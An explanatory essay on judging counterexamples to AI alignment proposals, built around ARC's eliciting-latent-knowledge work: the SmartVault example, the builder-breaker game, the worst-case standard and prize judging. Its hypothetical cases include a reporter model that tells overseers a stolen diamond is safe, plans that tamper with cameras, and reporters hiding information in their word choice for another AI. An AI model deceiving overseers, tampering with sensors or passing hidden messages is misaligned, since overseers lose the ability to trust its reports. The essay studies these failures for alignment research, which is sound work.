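# What counts as a valid counterexample to an AI alignment proposal

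## What an alignment proposal claims, and what would refute it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. An alignment proposal, or scheme, describes a way to train or oversee a system to that end. Few proposals come with a proof, and many concern systems more capable than any yet built, so researchers often cannot test them. Critics therefore often describe a case in which someone follows the proposal faithfully and still ends up with a system that acts against its overseers' intentions. They call such a case a counterexample. The word comes from mathematics, where the number 2 is enough to refute the claim that all primes are odd. Researchers find it harder to agree on counterexamples in alignment, because they seldom state a proposal as exactly as a theorem, and because a merely conceivable case may or may not count against a method meant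 for the actual world.

Almost all these proposals concern machine learning, in which programmers do not write out the rules a system follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process. A model is a network of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers feed the model many examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, measured as the loss. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers first pre-train a language model on text from across the internet, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets or reward it for outputs that human judges prefer.

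The overseers are the people who supply such judgments. They choose the data, mark answers right or wrong, and decide whether to use the model. Other AI systems may help them, but they can reward only what they can recognise.

The loss constrains a model only on its training examples. It does not determine how the model generalises, and models that agree on every training example can disagree on every other input. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog essay, gives the example of a language model trained on internet text, which may answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Suppose its developers mark that answer wrong, and mark as right the answer that nothing happens and that anyone who says otherwise is superstitious. A model could satisfy those labels by calling everything a superstition, including the danger of sticking a fork into an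 electrical socket. Adding the fork example to the data eliminates that rule, but others still fit, such as giving whatever answer would win the most votes on a question-and-answer site. Telling the truth is one of many rules that fit the data, and more examples eliminate some of the others but are not guaranteed to eliminate them all. Testing before release is of limited help because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

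### The claim in parts

A proposal is a promise about the inputs that the training data did not cover. Written out in full, the promise has this form:

*For every world w in a set W, and for every model M that training method T could produce in w, M does not fail in the sense F.*

A "world" here is one way the facts that matter to training might turn out, including how capable the model becomes, how it comes to reason internally, and what its overseers can detect. *T* covers the data, the loss, the algorithm and any rules for supervising the result. *F* defines failure, for instance as giving the overseers a false answer about whether they are safe. The promise covers every world in *W* and every model that *T* could produce there, so a single world in *W* where *T* could produce a model that fails in the sense *F* refutes it. The test case is that world with the relevant details filled in,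 and the failure story is the sequence of events that leads from following the proposal to having the bad model.

People who disagree about whether a counterexample is valid usually disagree about one piece of that sentence. Suppose a counterexample depends on a model that reasons in a way nobody has yet observed in a neural network. If *W* contains everything logically and physically possible, the counterexample stands, however unlikely it is. If *W* contains only worlds that one might reasonably expect, the proposal's defender can dismiss it, and the defender and the critic then have to agree on how unlikely a world must be to fall outside *W*. A defender may also have limited the claim to a small *W* from the start, such as worlds in which models are no more capable than their overseers. In that case, a counterexample involving a vastly superhuman model doesn't refute the claim.

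The phrase "could produce" is also ambiguous. A critic may take it to mean only that a bad model with low loss exists, while a defender may want some reason to think that gradient descent would find that model. It is often easy to describe a bad model that fits all the training data, but much harder to show that training would arrive at it, because training methods have an inductive bias, meaning that they tend to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

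Some stories end with a model that does something strange, and the parties dispute whether that counts as *F*, the failure. Many researchers also require competitiveness, meaning that the aligned system must cost little more and perform little worse than an unaligned one, since otherwise developers would have a strong incentive to build the unaligned one. By that definition, a perfectly honest model that takes a hundred times as much computation to train as an unaligned one is a failure.

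A loose description of *T* makes a proposal hard to refute, because its defender can fill in a detail after each objection, but it makes the proposal just as hard to believe. Critics and defenders therefore argue about how much a defender must specify before a critic owes an answer. A different complaint concerns the alternatives to *T* rather than the promise. A critic may correctly show that *T* fails in a certain world where every other method would also fail, including careful humans working without AI. The promise is then false, but the failure gives no reason to prefer another method to *T*.

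### The SmartVault

The best-known worked example is the SmartVault, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but do not know how to work the machinery, so they build an AI system to operate it.

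The core of that system is a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then considers many sequences of actions and carries out one whose forecast video should rate well. People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated.

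The search selects for actions that produce good-looking video, so a sequence that leaves a fake on the pedestal or feeds the camera a false picture can score as well as one that stops the thief. More cameras would help for a while, and Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install them. But they are unwilling to rely on this, partly because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and partly because they think it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

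The predictor offers another solution. Suppose that a robber will rig the camera and leave with the diamond, and that the predictor correctly forecasts a video in which the diamond never moves. It could hardly make that forecast reliably unless its internal computation reflected the rigging. Information that a model uses but does not display is called latent knowledge. The proposal is to elicit this knowledge by attaching a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter is honest, the owners can reject any plan that involves tampering, even if they don't understand how the tampering works.

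The difficulty starts with training the reporter. Nobody can reliably answer questions about plans that humans cannot follow, so those questions cannot go into the training data. The obvious method, and the paper's baseline, is to train only on easy questions. In these cases a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is crude enough for people to notice, and people who are sure of what happened write the answers. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer these questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. This hope has some basis, because the predictor already contains information about what is happening, and putting that information into words looks like the most natural way to answer.

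To test the method, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, used to calculate the probabilities of unknown values from known ones. They suppose that the people who write the answers also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack".

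In this world at least two reporters fit the training data perfectly. The direct translator finds the human description that matches the predictor's conclusions about each point in space, and answers from that description. The human simulator takes only the video and the sequence of actions from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe. People are right about what happened on the easy questions, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a stronger AI finds a plan that would fool a human observer. The direct translator then reports that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. With the human simulator in place, the search again favours tampering, because a plan that deceives people now gets a reassuring answer as well as a good video.

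Here, *T* is training on easy questions, *w* is the world in which the predictor and people reason with different Bayes nets, *M* is the human simulator, and *F* is a plainly wrong answer where the predictor's own computation held the right one. Christiano and colleagues concede that a real model would reason more messily, but they include *w* in *W* because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. On whether training "could produce" *M*, they show only that the human simulator and the direct translator have equal loss, so the training data do not favor the direct translator. They say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. If the people who write the answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

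Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this example into a theorem. They define a training strategy as an objective computed only from things the developers can observe, a procedure for sampling data from a limited set of conditions, and an algorithm that uses the data to train an agent. An evaluator, which may be a person or some other mechanism, rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator is always right under the training conditions but would be wrong under some others, an agent that answers honestly and an agent that matches the evaluator behave the same way in training but differently under those other conditions. A strategy that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may therefore output an "evaluation simulator", which is the human simulator generalised to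 any evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues give an example that uses computer code instead of diamonds. An agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate, and is then given code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot. The agent may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it.

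The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. "May output" means only that a bad outcome is possible, with no probability attached. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, so it does not apply to a method that inspects the model's internals or prefers simpler or faster reporters. And it assumes that agent and developers share one set of variables, so it does not cover cases like the SmartVault, where people and machines divide up the world differently. Within those limits, the theorem makes precise the SmartVault story's informal point that perfect feedback during training does not by itself rule out the human simulator.

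*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, and applies them to language models. It proposes a different *T*, which trains the model under many grades of oversight, from poor to good, so that in use it can draw on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator. The model must again generalize beyond its training data, from the best oversight available in training to an ideal evaluator, and a critic would look for the counterexample there.

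Christiano and colleagues organise such criticism as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a test case in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may then contest the scenario, either by pressing the breaker for details until an inconsistency shows or by arguing that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must look for another counterexample. Otherwise, the builder must come up with another method.

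Training on easy questions fails against the human simulator, so the builder next has a trusted person write the answers. This person operates the vault, tries to trick the people watching, and records what really happened. The method defeats the human simulator, which answers as a watcher would and so gets the successful tricks wrong. The breaker responds with a stronger bad reporter, which still reasons only with human concepts but as thoroughly as possible, like a watcher who checks every weakness in the camera that a person could think of. This reporter sees through all the operator's tricks and fits the new data. It fails when a more capable AI exploits something no human understands, such as an obscure fact about how transistors behave.

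Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end either with a method that appears to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can devise. The rules do not settle every round, because the researchers have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know that its answer is wrong. Until someone finds one, they leave the verdict to human judgment.

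## The conditions a single counterexample must meet

Since people decide who has won a round, most of ARC's rules concern what the builder and the breaker must show them. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps. In the opening round of the SmartVault game they went like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy: train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence.
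2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that test case: the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead: the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

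A builder who loses the argument at step 5 can often revise the desired reporter before giving up the strategy, for instance by borrowing ideas from the bad one. By then both sides have committed to a specific model, so they can argue about two reporters in one described world instead of about training in general.

### Who has to prove what

At step 5 the builder can press the breaker for details, argue that training would find the good reporter, or object that the breaker's simplifications have left out something important. For example, Christiano and colleagues represent human learning as changes to a Bayes net, but they accept that a builder could name a property of real learning that this misses and demand a test case that has it.

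Even with these rights, the builder still has most of the work to do. Suppose the builder hopes that honest AI assistants will teach people everything the predictor knows, so that people can label even the subtlest tampering correctly. The breaker replies that, even with AI help, people may need far more computation to discover and understand some facts than gradient descent needs to learn them. Teaching people would then take much more computation than training the predictor did, so the method would not be competitive. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the explaining model would take significantly more computation to train, but they don't prove it. The builder could win by giving a good argument that groups of people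 can learn anything gradient descent can learn. Otherwise, the builder can ask whether people could learn the missing fact through particular experiments. If the breaker answers "no" every time, the breaker wins unless the builder can find a contradiction in the answers.

The burden of proof therefore lies with the builder. In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a follow-up post about other researchers' ideas for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that the builder must show that a concern is impossible. ARC claims only that the failures it describes are possible and does not estimate their probability. It then offered outsiders prizes for playing the builder. The contest rules, in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, list nine features of a difficult world. For example, the predictor's Bayes net is arbitrarily larger than the human one, and some tampering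 leaves no trace that any later action could reveal. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features or include an argument that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with each other.

The breaker must describe a concrete world and a concrete reporter. A general suspicion that training might go wrong is not enough. Christiano and colleagues also decline to consider some bad reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect that realistic regularisation, meaning extra loss terms that penalise things like needless complexity, would deal with such reporters.

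### Understanding, error and knowledge

A consistent scenario with a bad reporter counts as a counterexample only if the breaker argues that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

Because the model must understand the question, a counterexample cannot rest on confusion over words. A model understands "Is the diamond still in the room?" well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms. For an answer to be unambiguously wrong, the question should usually concern something concrete that people can easily grasp, even if they could not follow the events that led up to it. People can understand that the diamond is gone without knowing how it was stolen. The event should also be a central example of its kind. Christiano and colleagues contrast a central case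 of robbery, in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off, with one that is not central, in which the thief replaces its atoms one at a time over many years.

A counterexample must involve a fact that the model knows. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the people, even the direct translator will report that all is well, so the case does not count against the builder's proposal. The clearest evidence of knowledge is that the model correctly predicts an event's observable consequences while reporting that the event did not happen.

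An appendix to the same report breaks this idea of knowledge into seven criteria. Take the question "Is the camera showing what is really happening?", and suppose that a robber has rigged the camera and the reporter answers "yes". The breaker would want to establish the following:

1. The question concerns a definite fact about the world, and its meaning is just as clear in the relevant training examples. Whether the camera works is such a fact.
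2. The model's answer is very different from the better one, as "yes" is from "no".
3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. A working camera would show the robber.
4. The model understands how people use the relevant words, and answers correctly when people can judge the fact for themselves.
5. The fact matters to the model's loss. The best forecast of the video depends on whether the camera works.
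6. Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model achieves a lower loss because it does.
7. The same feature is helping on this particular input. The predictor forecast a quiet room, and had the camera worked, that forecast would have been badly wrong.

The sixth criterion distinguishes information that a model uses from information that merely correlates with something inside it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a looser standard. It looks for patterns in a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) that robustly track the true state of the world, but it does not require that this tracking be the reason the model performs well. The researchers built 12 datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors, so that they could look for such patterns where a model's output is untrustworthy.

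Christiano and colleagues do not treat their seven criteria as necessary for knowledge, and they admit that they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary situation. The seventh criterion shows why this caution is justified. It compares the real world with "some kind of counterfactual" in which the model's answer would have been better, and the result depends on which counterfactual one picks. Suppose the thief leaves a perfect fake, and the question is whether the diamond is in the room. If the real diamond had stayed there, the camera would have shown the same picture. On the simplest reading, the forecast would then have been just as good, so the criterion is not met, even though a predictor that foresaw the swap clearly knew about it. Meeting all seven criteria would not guarantee a win for the breaker either, since the builder could still try to argue that the model did not really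 know.

### Border cases

Christiano and colleagues work through several cases in which it is unclear what a correct answer would be. In one, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Unknown to the overseers, tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron and so produced the 7. If the overseers ask why Bob said 7, a reporter may answer "randomness", which contradicts nothing people believed because they had no further explanation in mind. In another case, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. Here people do have an explanation, which is that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes "Paris", a reporter that says Bob learned the answer in school is unambiguously wrong.

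The machines are equally strange in both cases, but the reporter confirms a false account that people already hold only in the Paris case, so only that case is a counterexample. Most people would still want to know about machines in Bob's brain whatever number he picked, but Christiano and colleagues treat that danger as a separate problem instead of broadening their conditions to cover it.

The ship of Theseus is the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after people have replaced all its planks. A version with a chair is more useful for testing a reporter. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while its overseers think in terms of solid objects that persist. If they ask whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should say yes, even though nothing in its own description stays the same. If someone swapped the chair for an identical one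 at 7:05, then "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" is unambiguously wrong. If someone instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, it is debatable whether it is the same chair, but the claim that nothing happened to it is still plainly false. A breaker can therefore often avoid ambiguity over identity by asking why the object looks the same.

Changing the question helps less in the miasma case. Suppose the AI believes that viruses cause flu, while its overseers believe that miasma, or bad air, causes it. Christiano and colleagues' intuition is that if ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the overseers' only explanation for such a pattern, the AI should say that miasma was present. If a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should not say this. But Christiano and colleagues would never accept a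 case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' theory is too poor for claims about miasma to be unambiguous. The breaker could do better by asking whether somebody poisoned the guests, since the overseers understand poison. Whether a failure is unambiguous therefore depends on what the overseers already understand, and a question that is too vague for people who believe in miasma might be a fair test for people who know about viruses.

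### A round with numbers

In one round of ARC's follow-up post, the builder suggests that people who believe the diamond is safe should ask another AI to design an experiment that would prove them wrong. For example, the AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. The breaker points out that an experiment can itself tamper with the sensors. If the second AI can make any room look suspicious, people learn nothing when it does so. The builder then proposes measuring the experiment's length. Exposing existing tampering should take fewer steps than faking it from scratch, so people could treat a room as suspicious when a short sequence of actions is enough to make it look that way.

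In the breaker's test case, the Alignment Research Center supposes that if an AI tampers for 10*N* + 100 steps, the result takes *N* steps to undo. A 200-step attempt (*N* = 10) takes only 10 steps to undo, and the builder's test catches it. A 1,100-step attempt (*N* = 100) takes 100 steps to undo. Let *c* be the number of steps needed to make an untouched room look suspicious. If the AI tampers for more than 10*c* + 100 steps, *N* is greater than *c*, and the tampered room looks safer than the untouched one.

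ARC takes the 1,100-step case to be enough, on the ground that 100 steps is more than tampering from scratch would require. That holds only if *c* is less than 100, whereas the simple attempt in the same example takes 200 steps. With *c* = 200 the AI has to go on for longer:

| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo (*N*) | How the room looks if *c* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Much more suspicious than an untouched room |
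| 1,100 | 100 | More suspicious than an untouched room |
| 2,100 | 200 | The same as an untouched room |
| 3,100 | 300 | Safer than an untouched room |

The correction doesn't help the builder, because whatever the value of *c*, some larger *N* defeats the test. The builder would have to challenge the formula, perhaps by showing that the time needed to undo tampering cannot keep growing, or limit how many steps the AI may take. ARC gives no reason to think real tampering would obey the formula, and its rules don't require one. The error is also clear-cut. The diamond is missing however long the AI has worked on the sensors, and people who relied on the test would label the room safe. A reporter trained to match their labels would learn to do the same.

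### Whether human judgment can decide

Critics object that nobody has defined "knowing". Without a definition, a builder could answer any counterexample by denying that the model knew, and a breaker could defend a poor one by insisting that it did. Christiano and colleagues rely on human judgment because they have no formal definition. They call this unsatisfying and don't expect a definition until someone solves the problem. They reply that the gap has made little difference so far, since every existing approach fails in some case where people have little doubt about what the model knew. If researchers reach a method whose only failures are debatable, they will already have made significant progress, and the method may even be safe enough to deploy.

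The reply relies on people being able to recognise a case of a concept without being able to define it, as philosophers routinely do. Someone who glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people agree that this person does not know the time. That judgement is enough to refute the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, even without a better definition. But people have long practice in judging what other people know and very little in judging what neural networks know. The SmartVault verdict seems secure partly because Christiano and colleagues stipulate what is inside the predictor, including something in its Bayes net that reflects the tampering, whereas a trained network comes with no such description.

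The reply also works better for a breaker attacking one method than for someone arguing that no method could work. The breaker can choose the clearest available case of a model knowing the answer. The other critic has less choice, because the cases where an honest answer seems impossible to get are often those where it is doubtful that the model knew it.

Making a test case more exact can remove some of the reliance on judgment. In one appendix, Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The predictor reasons about cells, while people reason about objects made of many cells. Both reporters are written as short programs. The direct translator adds up the probability of every history of the grid that has the object's cell pattern at the right place and time. The human simulator works out what a person would observe, and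 then what that person would conclude. The example includes the predictor's probabilities, so nobody has to guess what it knows.

Judging was harder in the contest run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave 24 more $1,000 each. ARC admits to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. The difficult decisions it describes were about whether a counterexample was new, rather than what a model knew, because a proposal deserved a prize if it survived all the counterexamples that ARC had already listed.

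Several entrants, for instance, wanted to penalise reporters that use too many of the predictor's activations. ARC replied that a reporter can sometimes predict what people will believe from fewer activations than it needs to determine the truth, so the penalty may favour dishonesty. This counterexample is technically different from one in ARC's original report against a related penalty, but it has the same structure. ARC found it "a little bit ambiguous" whether proposals that fail in this way deserved a prize. The decision was easier for most of these entries because they had other components that required a more complex counterexample.

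Another group of proposals rewarded the reporter when its answers were useful to a second AI. A dishonest reporter could exploit this by hiding information for the second AI in its choice of words. ARC judged that this trick is essentially always available, so proposals defeated by it received only an honourable mention. Some entrants blocked this trick, and ARC's counterexample then needed a reporter that hides information in its choice among the possible worlds consistent with what people saw. ARC considered this a substantive additional assumption about the world and awarded those proposals prizes. People could agree completely on what every model in these examples knew and still disagree about how much the breaker had assumed. ARC was both breaker and judge, so an entrant who disagreed had no independent referee.

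Joe Carlsmith gives a more general reason for doubt in an essay on using AI to automate alignment research. In some fields, he notes, researchers can check their work against a number, such as a language model's loss. In most sciences they can check it by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and futurism, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. He believes that thinking and arguing provide some signal, but he considers the human record in such fields weak because disagreements there are widespread and persistent. He counts developing and criticizing alignment approaches that nobody can yet test as conceptual research, and the game of builder and breaker fits that description.

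Christiano and colleagues share the worry about research that lacks anything like experiment or proof, but they think their game gives strong enough feedback. They can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and they count being unable to make an idea more precise as a failure they can learn from. The Game of Life example supports their view because a reader can check it much like a short proof. The contest's list of nine features supports it less, because if no builder finds a contradiction among the features, there may be none, or nobody may have looked hard enough. The breaker wins in either case, so a sound method could lose to a world that is in fact impossible.

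## Why one possible failure may be enough

In the game of builder and breaker, it does not help the builder to point out that a test case is very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues write that if the predictor happens to work like the Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is", the training strategy is not allowed to fail. This rule, the worst-case standard, includes every logically consistent and physically possible world in *W*, the set of worlds that a proposal's promise covers.

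How likely a method is to fail doesn't affect whether it meets the worst-case standard. Suppose researchers knew of a thousand equally likely ways the world might be, and knew that method A would fail in one of them and method B in 999. Neither method would meet the standard, so a method that "fails in the worst case" may still be very likely to work.

The standard is much more lenient about what counts as a failure, since the builder loses only if the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may happen that people can neither understand nor ask about. They think there is a good chance that meeting this modest demand would be enough for safety, because an AI that reliably keeps people safe gives them time to settle the harder questions themselves.

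### A deliberately simple test case

Christiano and colleagues know that a real predictor would be messier than a Bayes net. They use a Bayes net because it lets them state what the predictor has inferred, what an honest reporter would do with it, and what a dishonest one would do instead.

The rule that one possible failure is enough would justify testing proposals on a predictor that uses a Bayes net, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also gives the builder other reasons. It argues that a messy predictor would probably still use something like a Bayes net among its other methods, so a solution would have to handle one anyway. The report also considered several other simple test cases, and similar counterexamples applied to all of them. It adds that it would be odd for a method to work on complicated predictors and fail on this one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie.

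That last argument holds only if complexity never helps the builder, but it might. A network trained partly on human writing could contain a readable trace of the idea "diamond", which a reporter could learn to use. The predictor in the test case contains no such trace, so a method that depends on finding one would fail there but might still work on the networks people actually build. Christiano and colleagues expect complexity to make an honest reporter harder to train, if it makes any difference. A builder could reasonably contest that judgement about real networks, but even if the builder were right, the method would still fail under the worst-case standard.

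The Bayes net that the people in the story use to reason is no more realistic. But people who reasoned that way could exist, and they too would want a reporter that told them the truth.

A method that survived the Bayes net would still have to face messier predictors, and Christiano and colleagues expect that stage to involve experiments.

### Failure without warning

Christiano and colleagues' main reason for such a strict rule concerns timing. Their argument has four premises:

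1. Developers will build AI systems that surpass people in important areas.
2. A method may work on weaker systems only because of some condition that stronger ones will break, such as that the system cannot outsmart the people who check it.
3. The condition may stop holding soon after systems reach human level, and researchers may get no clear warning until the danger is close.
4. They would then have too little time to invent another method.

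"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that researchers should look for methods that work however far developers scale up their models and whatever those models learn. Adding cameras to the SmartVault, the paper's hypothetical AI-controlled vault, doesn't meet this standard, because the cameras help only if the AI happens to be unable to fool them.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. If failures came gradually, or if researchers could reproduce them on a small scale, they could repair their methods along the way. Christiano himself suggests ways to run such small-scale tests in an interview with Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP. People who lack some expertise could train an AI system on a task that requires it, and experts could then check the results. Or people who cannot see could train a model to describe pictures. In both cases the trainers can't judge the answers themselves,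 as all of humanity would be unable to with a superhuman system, but someone else can.

Such rehearsals reveal only the failures that existing models are capable of. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought the models of the time were too weak to show some of the problems that worried them. They feared that the world would urgently need the answers soon after such experiments became straightforward.

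Someone can accept all four premises without accepting the worst-case standard. The premises support looking for a method that keeps working as systems improve along any path developers might realistically take. They do not establish that the method must also work in a world nobody expects. That conclusion requires a further premise, that researchers cannot tell in advance which worlds are realistic. This premise is reasonable for questions such as how a vastly more capable network will represent the world, but weaker for anything researchers can measure in existing networks and track as the networks grow.

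### Unlikely cases as a way of working

The standard also makes research quicker, because researchers can refute a training method in the worst case with one consistent story of how it could fail. They don't have to forecast what the method will do, which would require knowing what large networks learn, how they generalise, and how both change with size.

Christiano told Filan that he builds these stories by writing a few lines of informal code that a network might be executing, inventing a simple world in which that code would do well in training, and adding an assumption about gradient descent that fits what researchers know. In one story, the code searches for an action that it predicts will put smiling faces on camera, and the easiest way to do this in that world is to kill everyone and hold up pictures of smiles. He then strips the story down to the simplest conditions that still lead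 to disaster and looks for a training objective that would produce a good model in that case alone. He leaves combining the solutions to different cases for later, and regards it as mostly a formality at this stage. He is "pretty lax" about how plausible the stories are because he hopes to end up with an algorithm for which it is very hard to come up with any such story.

A strict rule can also narrow the search. If some method does work in every possible world, researchers who insist on one can discard most candidates immediately. Cryptographers similarly assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a cipher that is secure against one is also secure without one. In general, a solution to the hard case also solves the easy case, but the reverse may not be true.

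The comparison with ciphers has a limit. Removing the eavesdropper makes the cryptographer's problem strictly easier, but a messy predictor is not an easier version of a Bayes net, so a method that handles the Bayes net may not handle the messy predictor. The breaker's simple worlds are good for filtering out bad ideas, but a method that passes them still has to work in complicated ones.

Christiano told Filan that two groups of researchers doubt his search will get anywhere. Those around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are very pessimistic about aligning anything that resembles present-day deep learning. Many at machine learning laboratories are more hopeful than he is about existing techniques, or would rather collect data on what actually goes wrong. Both groups expect his method to end in years of "going around in circles" until he gives up. The method's speed does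 not answer a different complaint, that a quick way of rejecting proposals may reject good ones.

### When something searches for the weak case

The rarity of bad plans gives the SmartVault's owners very little protection when its search favors such plans. Suppose that one in a million possible plans would fake the camera picture convincingly. An operator who chose plans at random would almost never pick one. But the SmartVault's search ranks plans by how good the forecast video looks. If the search covers ten million plans, about ten of them would fake the picture, and one of those may well rank first.

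Christiano gives Filan the example of an AI that sets up a pleasant village in front of a camera while the rest of the world goes to ruin. Very few sequences of actions produce that picture, but the AI finds one because it is searching for a good picture. A system deliberately trying to get past its overseers would search in the same way, so blocking some of its routes would achieve little if others remained. In this setting, it is sensible to assume that the system will use any weakness it can find.

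Critics often extend this reasoning from the plans a model might choose to the models that training might produce, but it does not hold in the same way there, because gradient descent selects for low loss, not for harm. Suppose that one in a million of the models that fit the training data is hostile, and that nothing in training favours the hostile ones. Developers who train a few models will almost certainly never produce a hostile one. If half of the fitting models are hostile, each model they train has an even chance of being hostile. A hostile model is possible in both cases, but the risk depends on how common such models are and whether training favours them.

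The human simulator is an intermediate case. When the people who label the data make mistakes, it has the lower loss, so training selects it for a reason unrelated to hostility. A breaker who can show that training favors a bad model has a much stronger case than one who shows only that such a model exists.

Two further reasons to worry about improbable failures depend on probabilities, so they support a weaker standard than the worst-case one. One is that small risks add up. If a plan could fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. It makes sense to assign people to prevent each failure, but no single one is a good reason to abandon the plan.

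The other reason is that extra research may do the most good in worlds where alignment is hard, even if those worlds are unlikely. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, rises with the amount of research along an S-shaped logistic curve. A little extra research then raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.01 when *p* is 99%. Now suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy (*p* = 99%) and a 10% chance that it is hard (*p* = 50%). Weighted by these probabilities, the benefit of extra research is proportional to about 0.009 in the easy world and 0.025 in the hard one. This person should concentrate on the hard world, although it is nine times less likely. By the same calculation, someone who expects disaster should concentrate on worlds that are better than they expect.

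In both calculations, a world with a one-in-a-billion chance contributes almost nothing. A critic who argues in either of these ways therefore needs to give the builder an estimate of how likely the failure is, which the worst-case standard never requires.

### What the standard costs

The simplest objection is that no method can meet the standard. Every method that learns from a limited set of examples relies on an assumption about how the learning will carry over to other cases, and a breaker can usually describe a world in which that assumption is false. The builder must then show that this world is impossible, which is far harder than showing it is unlikely.

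Christiano and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless, and they cite their own progress as evidence. At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. Several of their techniques now seem to handle the simplest version of that problem. One penalises a reporter for the time it takes to compute an answer, on the reasoning that a human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. None of the techniques succeeds in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure that the obstacles came from one fundamental difficulty, and thought they might be many separate technical ones. This is encouraging, but researchers would also be likely to keep meeting different obstacles if the task were impossible for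 a reason nobody had yet identified.

Another objection is that the standard rejects methods that would work. Christiano, the person most closely associated with the worst-case standard, largely agrees that it could, and he did not think that failing it made a method useless. He told Filan that he found it "fairly plausible" that the best existing practices would be enough for a good outcome if a competent team that cared about alignment applied them well. If he became convinced of this, he would probably switch from developing new algorithms to bringing everyday practice up to the limit of what researchers already know.

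Hearing that both methods are refuted does not help a developer choose between method A, which fails in one world out of a thousand, and method B, which fails in 999. The developer needs a rough idea of how likely each method is to fail. Waiting for a method that never fails may also be dangerous, since other developers may not wait.

Some of the reasons Christiano and colleagues give for their research still hold despite this objection. If experiments show that existing methods are breaking down, researchers will be able to choose from alternatives that have already been thought through. Ideas that fail in the worst case may still be useful in a best-guess approach or in combination with other training methods. Knowing where a method fails also helps people judge how far to trust it. All of these benefits involve considering probabilities again when people use the results. The worst-case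 standard is therefore easier to defend for choosing which idea to work on next than for deciding what a developer may deploy.

### The authors' odds, and what followed

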